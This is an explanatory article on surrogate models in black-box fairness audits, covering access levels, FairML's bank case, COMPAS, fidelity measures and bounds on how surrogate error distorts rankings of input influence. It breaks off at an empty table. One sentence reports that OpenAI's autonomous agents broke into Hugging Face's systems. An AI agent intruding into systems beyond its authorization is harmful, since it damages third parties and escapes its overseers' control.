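# Surrogate models in black-box audits: how errors in a learned copy distort the ranking of inputs

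## Auditing a model known only from its records

A surrogate model is a model fitted to the recorded inputs and outputs of another model in order to study that model indirectly. Auditors use surrogates when a bank, a government office or a software company runs a scoring model that the auditors cannot inspect or run themselves. They train the surrogate on past cases to reproduce the original model's outputs. They then change one input at a time, measure how far the surrogate's output moves, and rank the inputs by influence.

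The ranked list of inputs describes the surrogate, which only approximates the original model. The surrogate's errors can reorder the list, hide an input that the original uses, or raise one that the original ignores. Auditors who have no access to the original most need to check the list against it, but they can't. Researchers also call a surrogate a mimic, a student or a metamodel; "copy" is a plain word for all of them.

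### Records, queries and weights

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define black-box access as the ability to observe how a system behaves on queries that the auditor chooses. An auditor with that access can submit two loan applications that differ only in gender and compare the answers. White-box access exposes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, treats these as cumulative levels, so an auditor with the weights can also send queries. It classifies logs separately, with documentation and training data, as "outside-the-box" access. An auditor can therefore have a log of every decision a system has made but no way to test it on a new case.

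An auditor who has only a model's records can neither query the model nor inspect its weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), by contrast, the auditor, an AI model called GPT-6 Astra, could call a function that returned the audited model's output for any array of inputs it wrote. In a secondary condition, the experimenters also loaded the weights of two of the audited networks. Records are a fixed set that covers only the people who applied, and they may not include two people who differ only in gender.

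Papers differ in what they mean by "black-box access". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the term to any investigator who has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, whether or not that investigator can send queries. Here, "black box" means the model under audit, whose workings the auditor cannot see, and never a level of access to it.

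When an auditor has only a model's records, it is often because the owner refuses to give more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trace this resistance to trade secrets and personal data, and note that outsiders can already reverse-engineer features of a model or extract its training data through a bare query interface. They report that when OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the primary model involved. The paper's scale of access starts above records alone, because even at its lowest level, where the auditor sees only outputs, the auditor still sends the queries.

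Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. In their running example, a fictional assistant at a financial advisory firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The outside regulator has kept transcripts and version numbers, but later learns that the provider has changed the model. New queries would test the wrong system, so the old records are better evidence. Such records are becoming easier to find because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. But Dehghantanha and Homayoun give only low confidence to conclusions that a regulator draws from records by using a surrogate, and they list the uncertainty of surrogate-based findings among the field's open gaps.

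An auditor can answer some questions from the records alone. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine what a system did, from prospective ones, which can test it on cases that have not arisen. Whether women received lower scores than men last year is a retrospective question, which the auditor can answer by comparing average scores. The records don't show whether the model would have scored the same woman differently had the form said "male". That question is hypothetical even for a past applicant, so the auditor has to use the copy to estimate the answer.

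### A lender with five inputs

Suppose a lender uses a black-box model, f, to give each loan applicant a score from 0 to 100. The model takes five inputs: income, existing debt, missed payments, years in the current job, and gender. The auditor has records for 10,000 past applicants, each listing the five inputs and the score that f produced.

A perturbation changes or redraws one input while the others stay fixed. An auditor with query access would resubmit this applicant with an income of 30,000. If f then returned 54, the score would have changed by 8 points. The influence of income on the score is the typical size of such changes over many applicants, ignoring their sign. The ranking lists the inputs in order of influence. In this example, the true influences in f are 12 points for missed payments, 9 for income, 6 for debt, 3 for gender and 1 for years in the job.

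An auditor with only the records cannot compute any of these numbers, because the file has no score for the applicant with her income lowered to 30,000. It does include other people with that income, but they also differ from her in debt, job history and much else, so comparing her with them would mix the effects of several inputs. The auditor therefore fits a copy, g, to the 10,000 rows and uses it to score the altered applicant. That score is an estimate of what f would have given, and it may be poor, particularly when the altered applicant resembles nobody in the records.

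### When two rankings agree

Two auditors fit two different copies to the lender's records and obtain the rankings below, which stand next to the true one.

| Place | Black box | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments | income | missed payments |
| 2 | income | missed payments | gender |
| 3 | debt | debt | income |
| 4 | gender | years in job | debt |
| 5 | years in job | gender | years in job |

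The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Five inputs make ten pairs. Copy A puts eight pairs in the right order and reverses two (income with missed payments, and gender with years in the job), so its tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Copy B also has a tau of 0.6, because it reverses two pairs by placing gender above both income and debt.

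Top-k overlap is the share of the first k inputs in one ranking that also appear among the first k in the other, in any order. For k = 3, Copy A scores 3 out of 3 because it has the right three inputs, and Copy B scores 2 out of 3 because it has gender in place of debt. For k = 1, Copy B scores higher because it ranks the right input first and Copy A does not. An overlap score therefore means little unless the auditor chose k beforehand.

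Auditors have good reason to give more weight to the top of the ranking, because the leading inputs account for most of the movement in the score and are the ones a firm will have to explain. Further down, neighbouring inputs often differ so little that their order hardly matters, but tau gives a swap there the same weight as a swap at the top.

This rule fails for protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender or race on which the law forbids discrimination. They should rank at or near the bottom in a model that does not discriminate. In the lender's model, gender has an influence of 3 points, enough to decide the outcome for an applicant close to the cut-off. Copy A moves gender from fourth place to last, which makes the lender look better than it should and leaves top-3 overlap unaffected. Copy B moves gender to second place, which makes the lender look far worse. The two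 copies have the same tau but would lead to opposite audit reports. The auditor therefore needs the protected attribute's influence in points as well as its rank, because even the last-ranked input can have a substantial effect if every input does.

### FairML and the bank's credit limits

FairML, a toolbox from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an early example of a fairness audit that uses only a model's records and studies a learned copy in place of the model. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (Adebayo and Kagal, 2016) describes the toolbox's central algorithm, and Adebayo's master's thesis, *FairML* (2016), gives a fuller account.

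The algorithm tries to remove one input from the data completely and see how much worse the model then performs. Deleting the column is not enough, because inputs such as income, age and education correlate with gender and carry part of the same information. Adebayo and Kagal therefore also adjust every remaining column. If x_i is the column to remove and x_j any other column, they replace x_j with

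x_j* = x_j − ((x_i · x_j) / (x_i · x_i)) x_i,

where the dot stands for multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding up the products. The new column is orthogonal to x_i: the products now sum to zero. When the columns hold deviations from their averages, that is the same as having no linear correlation.

For example, four applicants might have gender coded 1, 1, −1, −1 and incomes that differ from the average by 6, 2, −2 and −6 thousand. The products of the two columns sum to 16, and the squares of the gender column sum to 4. The formula divides 16 by 4 and so subtracts 4 times the gender column from income, which leaves 2, −2, 2 and −2. The average incomes of the two groups were 8 thousand apart and are now equal, while the differences within each group are unchanged.

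The model then runs on the adjusted data. The removed input's score is |b − b_new|, where b and b_new are the model's performance before and after the adjustment. Performance is mean squared error for a numerical output and accuracy for a classification. The procedure repeats for each input, and the scores give the ranking. Since the projection removes only linear relationships, Adebayo and Kagal first add transformed versions of the inputs, such as logarithms and powers, to remove some nonlinear ones too.

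This quantity measures a change in error, whereas the influence in the lender example measures a change in output. Computing it also alters the other inputs, which a single perturbation leaves alone. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use redlining to distinguish direct from indirect influence. Lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postal code, which in a segregated city is nearly equivalent to race. Perturbing race alone shows no direct influence, but race still affects the decisions indirectly through the postal code. FairML's projection captures the linear part of that indirect influence.

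Adler and colleagues assumed that the auditor can run the model on altered data. Adebayo and Kagal could not always do so, so in those cases they fitted their own classifiers or regression models to the recorded outputs and ran the procedure on those. They warned that nothing ensures a close match between these copies and the black box. In the thesis, Adebayo goes further and says the copies are virtually guaranteed not to match perfectly.

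Adebayo also measured how much accuracy the ranking loses when a learned copy replaces the model. He used artificial models whose true ranking he knew, each a weighted sum of 20 inputs, with up to ten further inputs that had no effect, and scored the resulting rankings by Kendall's tau. The projection method did about 15 per cent better when it could query the model than when it had to use a learned copy. These models were easy to copy because they were purely linear and their inputs were independent, so the figure does not indicate the loss on a real scoring model with correlated inputs and interactions.

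In the real case, Adebayo and Kagal had demographic information on 400,000 customers of a large European bank and the credit limit that the bank's internal model had calculated for each of them. They imagined a regulator who has received complaints that the bank discriminates by gender, and ranked the inputs by three methods. Gender ranked low in all three, and they concluded that the bank's model was not overly dependent on it. Adebayo's thesis reports four rankings of the same data and a combined ranking, in which income, age and assets take the first three of thirteen places and the columns for "male" and "female" take the last two. Adebayo writes that an analyst with these results would "absolve the bank of any wrongdoings".

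The rankings cannot support that verdict. Adebayo and Kagal report no measure of how closely their copies reproduced the bank's credit limits, so a reader cannot tell whether the rankings describe the bank's model or a rough approximation of it. One of the methods in the thesis, the LASSO, is a form of linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients toward zero, so it would tend to erase a modest but real effect of gender.

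The coding of gender raises a further doubt. If "male" and "female" were ordinary columns of zeros and ones, the products of their entries would sum to zero, and the projection that removes "male" would leave "female" unchanged. The remaining column would still reveal each customer's gender, so the measured loss of performance would be small however much the model relied on gender. This does not imply that the bank discriminated, but the agreement of several rankings is weak evidence when all of them may miss the same small effect.

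### COMPAS

The bank's name and data stayed private. The public case that researchers return to most often is COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism (offending again), which has long drawn scrutiny for racial bias. ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained scored cases through a public records request to Broward County, which used COMPAS in its criminal justice system. The company behind the score supplied nothing. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted copies of the score to these records. They had fewer than 7,000 cases, compared with the bank's 400,000. They also did not know what kind of model COMPAS is, what data it was trained on, or which inputs it takes, and they found signs that the county's records lack some important inputs.

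## How a copy is fitted and what its fidelity score measures

Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare for auditors who have only records. The auditor chooses a type of model for the copy, fits the copy to the recorded scores, and tests it on records left out of the fitting. The test measures the copy's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs.

### Choosing the records and the class of model

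The records need not be the ones the owner used to train the model, and for COMPAS they probably were not. Tan and colleagues keep race and gender among the copy's inputs even when the owner says the model does not use them. If the auditor left race out, the copy would spread any effect of race over correlated inputs such as income, where it would be hard to see.

Records that cover a long period may mix several versions of a model. Tan and colleagues also studied loans from 2007 to 2011 at Lending Club, an online lender that publishes its loans and the grade it gave each one. They note that the company refreshes its models periodically, so a copy fitted to all five years may blend several models, and its ranking may not be exactly right for any of them.

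The class of model limits what the copy can represent. A linear model gives each input one fixed weight. A random forest averages many decision trees and can represent sharp thresholds and complicated interactions, but a person cannot easily read it. Tan and colleagues chose a class between these two, called iGAM, which has the form

g(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here h₀ is a constant, each hᵢ is a curve for one input, and each hᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The auditor can plot the curve for age and see how many points the copy adds or subtracts at each age. Tan and colleagues needed curves they could plot because they compare two models curve by curve. An auditor who only wants to perturb the copy and record the changes doesn't need to interpret its structure and can use whichever model class fits best.

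The type of model used for the copy can greatly affect its fidelity. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, fitted copies to the stored outputs of six language models that they had trained to assign grades to school essays. They had about 12,700 essays for each of three writing prompts and described each essay by 61 measurements, such as average sentence length and range of vocabulary. Three of their methods condensed the measurements into a few summary scores and fitted a linear model to those scores. These copies reproduced 26 to 86 per cent of the variation in the grades, while a random forest on all 61 measurements reproduced 81 to 95 per cent. The true gap is probably wider, because they tested the forest on new essays and the simpler copies on the essays used to fit them.

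The language models received the text of the essays, not the 61 measurements. A ranking from such a copy shows which measurable features go with high grades, but not what the original would do if average sentence length alone changed, because changing sentence length requires rewriting the essay.

### Fitting and holding out

The fitting procedure searches for the copy that makes the mean squared error as small as possible:

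L = (1/T) Σ (f(xₜ) − g(xₜ))²,

where T is the number of records and xₜ holds the inputs of record t. The difference e = f − g is the residual. Squaring makes one miss of 10 points cost as much as a hundred misses of 1 point, so the procedure works hardest on large errors and tolerates small ones spread over many people. Every record also counts equally, which leaves small groups with little pull on the result. Only 0.5 per cent of the people in the COMPAS records were older than 70. That is fewer than 35 people, and the copy could be wrong about all of them at little cost.

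A flexible copy can also memorise chance patterns in the records and then match the model poorly for anyone else. The auditor therefore sets some records aside before fitting. Tan and colleagues describe using 70 per cent of the records for fitting, 15 per cent for tuning and 15 per cent for the final test, and repeating the split many times to get margins of error. Splitting by date is usually a harder test than splitting at random, because the population may change. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, a human analyst fitted copies to the models' outputs for stroke patients who entered a trial up to March 1995. For patients who entered later, the copies reproduced on average 95.9 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs.

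### Rescaled scores and a second model

Some risk scores do not rise in step with the actual risk. The Chicago Police Department published a score from 0 to 500 for the risk that a person would be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Tan and colleagues found that the actual rate of involvement hardly changed between scores below 350 but rose steeply above that. The department may have stretched the upper part of the scale on purpose, or the published records may differ from those it used to build the score.

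The correction, made before fitting the copy, is to learn a curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the observed probability at that score. The curve can only rise, so people stay in the same order. The copy is then trained to predict the converted scores. Tan and colleagues converted the scores for Chicago and Lending Club but not for COMPAS, whose scores already had a straight-line relation to outcomes.

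The conversion can change the ranking of inputs because influence is now measured in log-odds instead of points. An input that moves many people from 100 to 300 on the Chicago scale strongly affects the published score but barely affects the converted one. An auditor who wants to know what drives the published score should fit the copy to the raw numbers. The converted scale is better for comparing the score with real outcomes, which was Tan and colleagues' purpose.

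For that comparison, they train a second model of the same class on the same records and inputs, but with the real outcome as its target, and then subtract one model's curves from the other's. The two models agreed closely on the effect of prior offences. The copy of COMPAS assigned more risk to African Americans and to women, and less to white people and to men, than the outcomes warranted. It also rated people aged 18 and 19 as low-risk, which the outcomes did not support.

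A difference between the curves is evidence about COMPAS only if both models are good, and neither was. The second model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the person who reoffended about 74 per cent of the time. The copy's estimates were off from the COMPAS score by about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences, including little data for some groups and inputs missing from the records, but say they cannot tell which is correct. They also point out that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

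### Three ways to score fidelity

Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves anyone who scores 50 or more, and the auditor holds out five applicants.

| Applicant | Black box | Copy | Residual | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 48 | 50 | −2 | no |
| 3 | 75 | 71 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 35 | 38 | −3 | yes |
| 5 | 80 | 81 | −1 | yes |

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared residual. The squared residuals add up to 34, their average is 6.8, and the RMSE is 2.6 points. An error of that size is small if scores range widely and large if nearly everyone scores between 58 and 62, so judging the RMSE requires comparing it with the spread of the scores.

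R squared supplies one by comparing the residuals with the spread of the black box's own scores:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the black box's average score, here 60. The denominator is 1,398, so R² = 1 − 34/1,398 = 0.976. A perfect copy has an R² of 1. A copy that gives everyone the average score has an R² of 0, and a worse copy has a negative one. The relative error, E, carries the same information: it is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the black box's scores, here 2.6/16.7 = 0.16, and E² = 1 − R².

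Some papers instead report the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, which can be much higher than R². A copy with g = 30 + f/2 correlates perfectly with the lender's model, but its R² on these applicants is only 0.75. This copy halves the influence of every input, which does not change the ranking, but the auditor would report gender's effect as 1.5 points instead of 3.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the copy and the black box reach the same decision. In the table, it is 4 out of 5. The copy's largest error, 4 points for applicant 3, does not lower the rate, but the 2-point error for applicant 2 does because it puts the copy's score on the other side of the cut-off. Auditors often have to use this rate because many records contain only "approved" or "refused".

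Agreement is misleading when one decision is much more common than the other. If the lender approves 90 per cent of applicants, a copy that approves everyone agrees with the lender 90 per cent of the time. That copy's output doesn't depend on any input, so every influence computed from it is zero and it can't be used to rank the inputs.

A less crude copy can be just as misleading. Suppose the lender refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, 80 of them for missed payments and 20 under a rule that involves gender. A copy that refuses only the 80 matches the lender's decisions in 98 per cent of cases, but gender has no influence on its output.

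One remedy is to score approvals and refusals separately. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of AI models, lists this practice for unbalanced data and includes squared error and correlation among the common measures. The copy that approves everyone matches all the approvals and none of the refusals, so the separate scores reveal its failure. The copy that misses the gender rule still matches 80 per cent of the refusals, so its refusal score gives only a partial warning.

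### Fidelity for four public scores

Tan and colleagues fitted four classes of copy to each of four scores. Three were COMPAS, Lending Club and Chicago. The fourth, Stop-and-Frisk, is a published formula that estimates the chance that a person stopped by police has a weapon by adding up three yes-or-no facts about the stop. The table gives the RMSE on held-out records, so lower is better.

| Score (scale) | Linear model | iGAM without pairs | iGAM with pairs | Random forest |
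|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1–10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (2–36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago Police (0–500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-Frisk (0–5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Comparing the errors along a row can show what kind of model produced the score. The error for Lending Club falls sharply between the linear model and the iGAM without pairs, which suggests that some inputs have curved effects. For Chicago, the error falls most with the random forest, so the score probably contains interactions that single curves and pairs do not capture. A linear model reproduces the Stop-and-Frisk score exactly because that score is a weighted sum.

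For COMPAS, all four classes do about equally badly. None has an error below 2.0, so a more flexible class does not help. More records hardly help either. Fitting a copy doesn't require recorded outcomes, so Tan and colleagues could add another 3,000 people who had a COMPAS score but no recorded outcome. This reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. Cutting the fitting data to 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. They concluded that missing inputs are a bigger problem than the number of records, and a separate statistical test supported this conclusion.

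Comparing one row with another is harder because it requires the standard deviation of each score, and the table gives only the RMSE. The random forest's error for Chicago is 14 points on a 500-point scale, which is proportionally much smaller than its error of 2 points on COMPAS's 10-point scale. But an error of 14 would be poor if most people in Chicago had scores within 20 points of each other. As a rough calculation for COMPAS, if all ten scores were equally common, their standard deviation would be 2.87, and an RMSE of 2.0 would mean an R² of about 0.5. Such a copy would leave half the variation in the score unexplained, and its ranking of inputs would omit whatever drives that half.

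### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

A copy can closely match a model's predictions and still predict actual outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear copy to the network's predictions. The network had an R² of 0.87 against the actual costs. The copy had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, lower than the 0.78 reached by a linear model trained directly on those costs.

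The size of that gap probably depends partly on the network. The copy and the ordinary model are both linear, so the copy can do worse only by reproducing those of the network's errors that are linear in the inputs. If all the figures came from one set of records and an exact fit, such errors would account for 11 of the 13 per cent of variance that the network left unexplained. A better-trained network would have less of this error for the copy to reproduce.

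Eshbaugh also tested copies on California house prices, fitting them to the middle 80 per cent of the income range. Fidelity to the network was about the same there and in the top 10 per cent of incomes (R² near 0.65). But the copy's error on actual prices was larger than the network's in the middle range (0.72 against 0.52) and smaller in the top range (0.84 against 0.93), because the network was much less accurate there.

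These results don't count against using fidelity in an audit, because the auditor wants to know what the lender's model does, including its mistakes. A copy that corrected them would be a worse copy. Using accuracy as a substitute for fidelity can mislead the auditor. Suppose the auditor trains a model on who repaid, finds that it predicts repayment well, and treats it as a copy. If gender has no bearing on repayment, that model will give it no influence, even though gender changes the lender's score by 3 points. Hemenway and Wolfe report accuracy (the language models' agreement with human graders) separately from the copies' fidelity to the language models. They also interpret a copy's ranking only after measuring its fidelity.

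### What a held-out score leaves out

A fidelity score is an average over the held-out records, so a serious error confined to a small group may barely lower it. Suppose the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the model takes 10 points off the scores of women in their first year in a job, who make up 5 per cent of applicants. A copy that misses this rule but is otherwise perfect has a mean squared error of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The variance of the scores is 225, so R² = 1 − 5/225 ≈ 0.98, which most auditors would accept.

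*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* planted faults in models that predict death or disability after a stroke. One kind of fault lowered the predicted log-odds by 1 for a subgroup of 6 to 13 per cent of patients, which cuts the odds to little more than a third of their original value. None of the 42 terms in the analyst's copy could represent such a subgroup, yet the copy's R² never fell below 0.968 for the logistic regressions, including those with a planted subgroup fault.

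The quantity under audit may also be harder to reproduce than the scores in general. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a study of fairness audits for language models, tracked a copy's accuracy as it was fitted to more of the black box's answers. The copy's agreement with the black box and the correlation between their rankings of cases rose steadily. Its error on the difference between groups, which the audit was meant to measure, became small and stable only after roughly 500 to 750 answers. The study's method therefore computes its bounds from the black box's scores, not the copy's.

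A held-out score applies only to the copy and the population that the auditor tested. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves a version of this for surrogates that stand in for experiments. Retraining the surrogate cancels its guarantee, and a change in the inputs weakens it. If β is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between the old and new input distributions, the bound on the chance of failure over N cases rises by N × β. With 100 cases, a shift of 0.01 raises the bound by 1, which makes it useless because no probability can exceed 1. In Eshbaugh's California experiment, the copy's R² against the network also fell when the inputs changed, from about 0.65 to 0.29 among the lowest 10 per cent of incomes, which the fitting data had excluded.

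An input's influence depends on how the output changes when that input changes, but a held-out score tests only the outputs. If income and years in the job always rose together in the lender's records, a copy could attribute the effect of income to years in the job and still match the lender's score on every held-out record. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) therefore measure agreement on outputs separately from agreement on responses to altered inputs. They find that language models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt produced it.

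To test responses directly, the auditor needs the original model's output for the altered inputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes the RMSE of its copies on 50,000 artificial cases around a single input, and the original has to score all of them.

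## How error in the copy becomes error in an input's influence

An auditor who has only records can't test the copy's responses directly, but can use the size of the residual to work out how wrong they might be. This requires an exact definition of influence. Let x be a past applicant, and let x′ be the same applicant with input j redrawn, for example with the income of another applicant picked at random. The influence of input j on the black box is the root mean square change in the output over many applicants and redraws:

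I_j(f) = √( mean of (f(x′) − f(x))² ).

The formula works for any function of the inputs, so it also gives I_j(g), the input's influence on the copy, and I_j(e), its influence on the residual.

### An input's influence on the residual

The black box's output is the copy's output plus the residual, so any change in the black box's output is the sum of the changes in the other two. The table shows this for four applicants whose incomes were redrawn. An auditor who has only records could fill in only the copy's column.

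| Applicant | Change in black box | Change in copy | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Root mean square | 5.4 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The root mean square of a sum is never more than the sum of the root mean squares. This rule, the triangle inequality, gives

|I_j(f) − I_j(g)| ≤ I_j(e).

In the table, the two influences differ by 0.9 points, which is within the limit of 1.7.

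The error in an influence therefore depends only on the part of the residual that changes with that input. A copy that scores everyone 5 points too high has an RMSE of 5, but all its influences are correct because the residual never changes. By contrast, the residual of the earlier copy, g = 30 + f/2, changes by half as much as f does, so each influence is wrong by the full amount that the inequality allows.

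The auditor can't compute I_j(e), because it depends on the residual for altered applicants. The triangle inequality gives a limit here too:

I_j(e) ≤ (RMSE on the records) + (RMSE on the altered applicants).

Held-out records give the copy's RMSE on recorded applicants, but not on altered ones. Suppose the RMSE is 2.6 points on both. An input's influence on the copy can then differ from its true influence by at most 5.2 points, so gender, with a true influence of 3 points, could have any influence on the copy from 0 to 8.2. If the inputs are independent, altered applicants follow the same distribution as recorded ones, and the limit falls to √2 times the RMSE, or 3.7 points. If the inputs are dependent, redrawing one can create applicants unlike anyone in the records, for whom the copy's error may be far larger.

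Engineers can sometimes put an upper bound on a copy's error at inputs where they have never run the original. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (Janon, Nodet and Prieur, 2011) studies copies of simulations that solve partial differential equations. Substituting the copy's approximate solution into the original equation leaves a remainder, and the size of that remainder gives a guaranteed bound on the copy's error. An auditor has no such equation for the lender's model, so they can't calculate a bound this way.

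### Scoring the altered copy against the records

The influence I_j(g) compares two outputs of the copy. FairML instead scores an input by the change in mean squared error, which compares the copy's output on altered data with the black box's recorded output, so the score also depends on the residual.

Write Δg for the copy's change, g(x′) − g(x). The altered copy misses the recorded output by f(x) − g(x′), which equals e(x) − Δg. The original error b is the mean of e². Squaring the new miss, averaging it and subtracting b gives

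b_new − b = mean of (Δg)² − 2 × mean of (e × Δg).

The mean of (Δg)² is the square of the copy's influence, I_j(g). The rest is a cross term, which is twice the mean of the product of the residual and the copy's change. It is zero when the copy is perfect or when the residual is uncorrelated with the copy's changes. Otherwise its size can reach 2 × RMSE × I_j(g). With an RMSE of 2.6 points and an influence of 3, the squared influence is 9 and the cross term can be anywhere from −15.6 to 15.6.

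The next table shows what the cross term does in a simple case. The inputs are independent, and the copy is right about every input except possibly one, whose effect is linear. The first two columns give that effect in points per standard deviation of the input, and the rest are in squared points. The last two columns give the size of the change in squared error when the auditor redraws the input and when the auditor fixes it at its average. When inputs are independent and recorded as deviations from their averages, FairML's projection amounts to fixing the input at its average.

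| Effect in black box | Effect in copy | True influence squared | Copy's influence squared | Score, input redrawn | Score, input at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the copy doubles the input's true effect. Fixing the input at its average replaces an overestimate of 1 point per standard deviation with an underestimate of 1, so the squared error doesn't change and the score is 0. The input would come last in the ranking even though both the black box and the copy use it. In the third row, the black box doesn't use the input, and removing it makes the copy match the records better. Adebayo and Kagal take the absolute value of the change, so this improvement counts as influence, and the input gets the same score as one that the black box uses.

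Redrawing the input works better. If the inputs are independent, the score then equals the mean product of the black box's change and the copy's change. An input that the black box ignores scores 0 even if the copy uses it, so the cross term corrects this mistake. It can't correct the opposite mistake, shown in the last row, where the copy ignores an input that the black box uses. Altering that input doesn't change the copy's output, so the score is 0 under either method.

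### Panin's theorem

When the inputs are independent, a single number from the held-out records limits the error in every input's share of the variance. The Sobol index of input j is the share of the output's variance due to that input alone:

S_j = Var(E[f | x_j]) / Var(f).

To compute the numerator, average the output over all the other inputs at each value of x_j, then take the variance of those averages. The total-effect index, T_j, also includes every interaction that involves the input:

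T_j = E[Var(f | all inputs except x_j)] / Var(f).

Both indices run from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is twice its variance, so when the inputs are independent, T_j = I_j(f)² / (2 Var(f)). Ranking inputs by total effect therefore gives the same order as ranking them by influence.

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, proves that no Sobol index or total-effect index of the copy differs from the true one by more than E, the relative error. The theorem holds for any type of copy whose output is not constant, but it requires independent inputs and an E computed over the same input distribution as the indices. If the records follow a different distribution, Panin multiplies the bound by a factor that is not finite when some altered inputs lie outside the range of the records.

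The proof is geometric. Split f, after subtracting its average, into the terms that involve x_j and the terms that don't. With independent inputs these two parts are uncorrelated, and one can draw them as the perpendicular sides of a right triangle. The hypotenuse is the standard deviation of f. If α is the angle between the hypotenuse and the side for x_j, then T_j = cos²α. The copy has a triangle of its own, with an angle β. By a standard identity,

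|cos²α − cos²β| = sin(α + β) × |sin(α − β)|.

The RMSE is at least the distance from the tip of f's hypotenuse to the line along the copy's hypotenuse, and that distance is at least the standard deviation of f times |sin(α − β)|. Dividing by the standard deviation gives |sin(α − β)| ≤ E. The indices differ by sin(α + β)|sin(α − β)|, and sin(α + β) is at most 1, so they differ by at most E. The same argument covers the Sobol index if one side of the triangle is the term for x_j alone.

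The limit is much tighter for indices near 0 or 1. If the copy ignores an input, β is 90 degrees, so the true index, cos²α, equals sin²(α − β) and is at most E². Likewise, an input that the black box ignores has an index of at most E² in the copy. Panin derives a practical test from this, in which a total effect above E² in the copy shows that the black box uses the input.

### When the order of two inputs is certain

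Suppose two inputs have indices in the copy that differ by more than 2E. Even if the larger index is too high by E and the smaller is too low by E, correcting both leaves the larger one larger, so the black box must rank the two inputs in the same order. If the difference is smaller, the theorem does not determine the order.

Suppose the auditor's copy of the lender's model has influences of 12, 9, 6, 3 and 1 points, the inputs are independent, and the copy has no interactions. Each input's index is then its squared influence divided by 271, the sum of the squares. With R² = 0.99, E is 0.1. The table gives two ranges for each true index, one from the simple limit of plus or minus E and one from the inequality for the angles.

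| Input | Index in copy | Range from ±E | Range from the angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payments | 0.531 | 0.431–0.631 | 0.431–0.630 |
| income | 0.299 | 0.199–0.399 | 0.212–0.394 |
| debt | 0.133 | 0.033–0.233 | 0.073–0.208 |
| gender | 0.033 | 0–0.133 | 0.007–0.078 |
| years in job | 0.004 | 0–0.104 | 0–0.026 |

The 2E rule requires a difference of 0.2, and six of the ten pairs meet it. The rule confirms that missed payments come first, but it can't separate income from debt, or rank debt, gender and years in the job against each other. The ranges from the angles place income above debt and debt above years in the job. Gender's rank relative to debt and to years in the job remains unsettled.

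The auditor can still conclude that the lender's model uses gender, because gender's index in the copy, 0.033, exceeds E² = 0.01. Gender's true influence is between about 1.4 and 4.6 points. The index for years in the job is below 0.01, so the model may not use that input.

The 2E rule could settle the remaining pairs only with a far more accurate copy. The copy's indices for debt and gender differ by 0.1, so E would have to be below 0.05 and R² above 0.9975. For gender and years in the job, R² would have to exceed 0.9998. Ordering the inputs near the bottom of a ranking, where a protected attribute is likely to be, requires the most accurate copy because their indices are close together.

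E is estimated from held-out cases. Panin sets aside 15 per cent of the sample to measure it and reports that the resulting limits can be unstable when the sample is very small. A calculated margin that only just separates two inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that they are ranked in the right order.

### The limits at typical levels of fidelity

The next table applies the theorem to four levels of R².

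| R² | E | Difference that makes an order certain (2E) | Largest true index of an input the copy ignores (E²) |
|---|---|---|---|
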